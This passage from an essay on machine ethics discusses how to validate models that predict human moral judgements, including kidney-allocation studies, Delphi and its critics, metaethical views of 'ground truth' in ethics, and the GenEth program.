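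Predicting the judgements of people outside the sample is harder. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) reports that models fitted to individuals predicted kidney choices better than models fitted to groups, so knowing a person's group is a poor substitute for knowing the person. Krütli and colleagues found, in a survey cited in Keswani and colleagues' interview study, that ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred different policies for allocating organs. The kidney experiments used laypeople with no stake in the outcome, so a generator that matched them perfectly might not match transplant surgeons or patients.

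Testing the weights on new kinds of case shows whether they predict choices outside the scenes they were fitted to. Agrawal and colleagues used only scenes with pedestrians on both sides. They could use the weights from those scenes to predict choices between pedestrians and passengers, adding one weight for being a passenger. If people value a girl in the car differently from a girl on the crossing, beyond what that one weight explains, the prediction will fail. A random split of the original scenes can't reveal this because none of them include passengers.

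A prediction is more convincing if the researcher registers it publicly before collecting the data. The Moral Machine scenes allow over 11,000 combinations of three features, and at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 550 of them would appear significant by chance alone. A researcher who searches long enough can therefore find effects that seem to improve almost any generator. Agrawal and colleagues guarded against this by running preregistered experiments on three effects they had found with the network's help, which they call criminal dehumanisation, the age of responsibility, and asymmetric notions of responsibility. They report that the experiments confirmed all three.

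The strongest support would come from combining these precautions by registering a prediction about how new people will judge cases on which two plausible generators disagree. The three patients A, B and C would be good first cases, because a weighted sum and the "only if they are close" rule cannot both be right about them. Nowak has not yet tested AllotNet against people's judgements, because he has no usable human data.

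### Whose judgements, and on which day

A generator that passed all these tests would judge as people do, but treating its answers as good advice would still assume that people's judgements are the right standard. The kidney studies make this doubtful even for a single person. Keswani and colleagues consider someone who favours one patient on Monday and the other on Thursday. They ask whether a system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average of the two, or something else, and they think it depends on whether the person has changed their values or merely lost concentration. A person who is indifferent between two patients can choose either without being inconsistent, but, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the choice still matters to the patients.

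Some of the people interviewed about kidneys suspected that they gave too much weight to dependants because they were parents themselves, and they hoped a computer would be more objective. A model that reproduced their choices exactly would reproduce the bias they wanted to avoid.

The best-known dispute about this concerns Delphi, a language model that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations. On new examples from the same collection, Delphi gave the correct label 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a leading general-purpose model then. Delphi could also handle small changes of context. For example, it judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing a bear to save a child was acceptable, and that killing a bear to please a child was wrong. The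 public sent the online version over four million queries.

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people would say. They appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that ethics should start from the moral opinions of a wide variety of people. Rawls later added constraints from a theory of justice. In his method of reflective equilibrium, one sometimes changes the theory to fit common opinion and sometimes rejects common opinion as unjust. Delphi does only the part that starts from opinion. By this account, the crowd's judgements are a starting point for ethics, and some will turn out to be wrong. But Jiang and colleagues also call the training data a "moral textbook" and speak of teaching machines a moral sense, which suggests that its answers are right.

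Talat and colleagues (2021) replied that the task is impossible because morality is too complex and open-ended to learn in this way. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) summarise two of their other objections in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* The first is that averaging moral judgements tends to produce the view of the majority or the status quo, which can be mistaken. The second is that a model has no agency, so nobody can hold it accountable for a decision, although accountability is an important part of human morality. The first objection directly challenges the standard for correct answers. The second seems to concern who should make decisions, since a model could be right about every case and still be the wrong thing to put in charge.

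Fraser and colleagues also tested what Delphi had learned with questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral principles. Delphi's answers gave the most weight to personal autonomy, and they ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. They agreed with every statement that all people's welfare counts equally, and with none that harm can be justified for a greater good. Fraser and colleagues had predicted that Delphi's principles would resemble those of young, English-speaking North Americans, because most of the annotators probably belonged to that group, and they conclude that the results broadly match this prediction.

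The evidence has weaknesses. Little is known about the annotators of several datasets behind Delphi except that they worked on a crowdsourcing site. In early trials of one questionnaire, Delphi's answers agreed with every statement, so the researchers measured how strongly its answers disagreed with milder opposing statements, such as those with "sometimes" or "rarely". Its scores may partly reflect how it handles those words.

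If the finding is correct, its importance depends on what one wanted from Delphi. A model meant to predict its annotators' judgements should reflect their principles, so the finding would count as a success. For anyone who wanted moral guidance, it means that Delphi's answers would probably have been different if other people had labelled the examples.

Fraser and colleagues also give an example of an ordinary test that shows little about principles. Delphi rates running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would agree, but so would someone who thinks both acts are wrong and killing four is worse. They disagree about whether killing the one person is permissible, and comparing the two acts doesn't test that.

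### What "ground truth" could mean in ethics

A planted ground truth is whatever the researcher wrote down. When researchers call human labels "ground truth", the meaning of the term depends on what, if anything, makes a moral judgement correct. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies this question. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Anti-realists deny this in several ways.

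| View | What makes a moral judgement correct | What human labels are |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion | Fallible evidence of those facts |
| Relativism | The standards of a particular society | Evidence of those standards, if the labellers belong to that society |
| Expressivism | No independent fact, since moral judgements express attitudes | Records of attitudes |
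| Error theory | Nothing, since all claims that acts are right or wrong are false | Records of a shared mistake |

For a realist, collecting labels is like taking readings from many unreliable instruments. If 101 annotators judge a case independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if a common prejudice lowers each annotator's chance to 40 per cent, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time, and adding annotators will make it more likely to be wrong. The labels look equally reliable in both cases, so the realist needs another way to learn the moral facts, such as argument, to tell the cases apart.

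Labels based on people's quick verdicts could be wrong even under relativism, which appears to suit the makers of datasets best because it ties correctness to what a society accepts. A society's standards may differ from its members' quick verdicts. A community could be committed to equal treatment and still contain many people who judge a particular case unfairly. The labels would also not show what is right in another society.

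Anti-realism does not imply that the majority is right. An expressivist can condemn slavery in a society where nearly everyone approves of it, because condemning it expresses the speaker's own attitude rather than reporting what most people think. They would reject that society's labels as firmly as a realist would, though the two would explain the rejection differently.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that a benchmark for whether a system is ethical is impossible, because a benchmark compares answers with a ground truth and there is none in ethics that researchers could use. They recommend talking about values instead. Values always belong to somebody, so a researcher who claims to measure agreement with values has to say which values and whose.

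This is sensible advice about how to describe a result. Reporting a score of 92.8 per cent as "agreement with American crowd workers" is not misleading. The argument seems weaker as a proof that no moral test is possible. On almost any view except error theory, it is a mistake to say that torturing a child for fun is acceptable, and a test can include that case before philosophers agree on why. But a collection of such cases would cover little of what people want moral advice about.

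### Narrower claims

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, two of the designers of MedEthEx, accept that limit. They hold that machines should act on their own only in areas where ethicists agree about what is right. Their later program GenEth (2014) extends the method of MedEthEx to other kinds of dilemma. An ethicist enters cases and says which action is right, and the program searches for a principle that covers them all. To test the resulting principles, the Andersons asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas, including medical treatment and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88 per cent) matched the program's.

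Agreement among ethicists supports a moral claim better than a crowd's approval does, because ethicists have usually considered the objections to their view. But there were only five of them, and one worked on the project. Ethicists who share a training and a culture could also agree on something false. The restriction is difficult to apply too, because a principle is useful for deciding cases that nobody has discussed, and the developer does not yet know whether ethicists would agree about those cases.

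Other researchers avoid the question by claiming only to predict what people will judge, which requires no view about whether the judgements are right. Such a model has legitimate uses. For example, a hospital could use it to find out that the public will probably object to a new allocation policy, which would be worth knowing even if the public were wrong.

Jiang and colleagues describe later projects in which other researchers used Delphi to steer artificial agents in text-based stories towards social norms, and to help detect unsafe dialogue. If an agent is built to avoid whatever Delphi labels wrong, its developers are using Delphi's predictions as a standard of conduct. They therefore need a reason to think that the annotators' judgements are good enough for that purpose, even though Delphi's makers described it as a model of what people say.
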